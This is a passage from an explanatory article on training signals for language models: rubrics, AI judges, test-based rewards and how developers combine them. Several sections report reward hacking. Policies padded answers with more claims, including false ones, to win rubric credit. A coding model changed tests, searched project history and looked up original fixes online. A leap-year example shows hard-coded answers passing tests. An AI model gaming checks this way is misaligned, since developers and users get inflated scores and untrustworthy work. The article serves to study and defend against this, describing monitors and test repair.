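A model given a good reference answer could write rubrics about as useful as the doctors' own. That could save experts a lot of time, since writing one answer takes less work than writing a full set of criteria. But the test favoured rubrics, because HealthBench also grades with them and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, gave both the training rewards and the final marks. On a separate multiple-choice science test, rubrics also did better than direct scoring, by up to 7% in relative terms.

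Automatic rubrics can also repeat mistakes in the question. One chemistry question in the training set asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, so a policy scores higher by treating the word as real than by pointing out that it doesn't exist.

### Higher marks for worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study also from Scale AI, tested how far policies learn to exploit such gaps. The team trained policies on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. At regular intervals, they asked three leading models whether the policy deserved the credit it had just begun to get on particular criteria.

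The share of new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied a required statement, or mentioned the right topic without making the right point.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After training with the stronger judge on the medical questions, the three leading models chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

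The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to such criteria and only 8.6% to correctness or avoiding faults. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. The policies learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

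Other AI models, rather than people, judged these answers, so "worse" here means worse by those models' judgments. But AI judges are known to favour long answers, which makes their preference for the original model's shorter ones more convincing.

The team also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting stronger judges. They show the policy the rubric, let it write an answer, and measure how likely it would have been to write that answer without the rubric. As this likelihood rises, the policy is learning to do what the rubric asks without being told. In training with the weaker judge, the likelihood peaked midway, at around the same point as the marks given by the leading models, while the training reward kept rising to the end.

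### Tests and known answers

Verifiable rewards come from software that compares a model's answer with a known one or runs tests on a program it wrote, so they need no judge. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. DeepSeek R1 became the best-known example of this approach in 2025, when it showed how much training on checkable problems could improve a model's reasoning.

The method scales because one known answer can be used to mark any number of attempts from any model. DeepSeek's earlier mathematics project sampled about 9.2 million answers in each pass through its questions. Marking them with an AI judge at $0.06 each would have cost about $550,000 per pass. Comparing them with known answers costs almost nothing, and the known answers stay correct however much the policy changes.

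Developers can also produce programming tasks automatically. The Qwen Team starts with a real bug fix from the code-sharing site GitHub, separates the repair from its tests, and restores the software to its state before the repair. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The policy then gets a description of the bug and must write its own repair.

Automatic checks can't measure which of two correct explanations is clearer, or how well a reply comforts someone. They also score only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps behind correct answers. It also cites a study in which training with automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than training with either alone.

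### When models exploit the tests

A test checks only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose two tests check that a program identifies 2024 as a leap year and 2023 as a non-leap year. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes both tests, although it is wrong about 1900. A program that returns true for 2024 and false for every other year also passes. Both get full reward, even though the first is a flawed attempt at the leap-year rule and the second just hard-codes the answers.

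Widely used tests can accept faulty code. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites one study in which extra tests exposed faulty programs that the original tests had passed, and another which found that SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, had accepted incorrect repairs. Tests can also reject good work. The Qwen Team found tests that required the original programmer's spelling mistakes, and task descriptions that referred to private conversations. The team checked an AI judge against human labels, then used it to remove such tasks.

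A capable model can also look for the answer instead of solving the problem. The Qwen Team recorded everything its model did during training and found it searching the project's history, changing the tests and looking up the original fix online. The model retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Reinforcement learning would therefore make this behaviour more common.

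The team added a monitor that penalised known shortcuts, and updated the monitor's list as the model found new shortcuts. The table gives averages over three programming benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would have chosen the model that cheated. The first two rows also have a weakness, because the same monitor penalised shortcuts and counted them. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor missed, the passes it gained that way would appear in the first row.

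Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, tried to reduce reward hacking without training the model to hide it. Their system at Tencent leaves the reward for an exploit unchanged but repairs the flawed test during training, so the exploit stops working. Across 20 controlled experiments, this cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%.

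Other defences resemble ordinary computer security. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark whose graders treat the model's code as possibly hostile. They don't allow the code to read the expected results or change the score, and they give zero if any test fails to run. They also change the numbers in public tests, so a program with memorised answers fails. Before using the graders, the developers attacked them to find weaknesses.

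### How one laboratory combines the signals

The Qwen Team argues that a good training signal has to be cheap, reflect what the user wants and stay reliable when a model is optimised against it, and that existing signals usually meet only two of these requirements. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what a user wants. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts cover much of what a user wants and are hard to exploit, but they can't review millions of answers.

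The team therefore uses different signals for different work. It uses tests and the monitor for bug fixes. For web pages, it first used a judge with a rubric, which read the code and looked at screenshots, but the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced the judge with a system that opens the page in a browser, clicks buttons, fills in forms and scores a recording of what happened. Extra code then raised the score only if it changed how the page worked. When the team used this system to pick the best of four attempts as training examples, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

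For everyday programming requests, the Qwen Team uses reactions from the company's senior engineers. An AI judge reads each reply and records whether the engineer was satisfied and, separately, whether any complaint was fair. The team decided against training a reward model on these reactions because it expected a stronger policy to exploit that model. For long projects, where no set of tests could cover everything, an AI agent inspects the finished software, and the team uses its verdict to select training data.

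### What people still have to do

People still choose what the automatic signals should reward. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc for research, and thought a wider group should develop those for real products. A principle based on what a wise person would say leaves most of the decision to the AI judge, whose standard of wisdom comes from its training. An AI judge can apply a rule consistently, but when users disagree, as in the earlier example of jokes in medical advice, someone has to decide whose preference the rule should follow.

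Experts also supply much of the knowledge in a rubric, and the AI-written rubrics in the HealthBench experiment worked less well without a reference answer. Rubrics can also help human judges. The Qwen Team found its evaluators agreed more often when they had one, partly because they were less easily impressed by attractive web pages that didn't work.

Finally, people have to check the judges, which takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used an expert's labels on 320 responses. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, 320 labels are enough to measure that rate to within about 4 percentage points. They would cost about $1,300 at the $4.17 estimated earlier for an everyday comparison. The developer has to repeat the check during training with the policy's latest answers, because a judge, like a reward model, can become less accurate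 as the policy changes.
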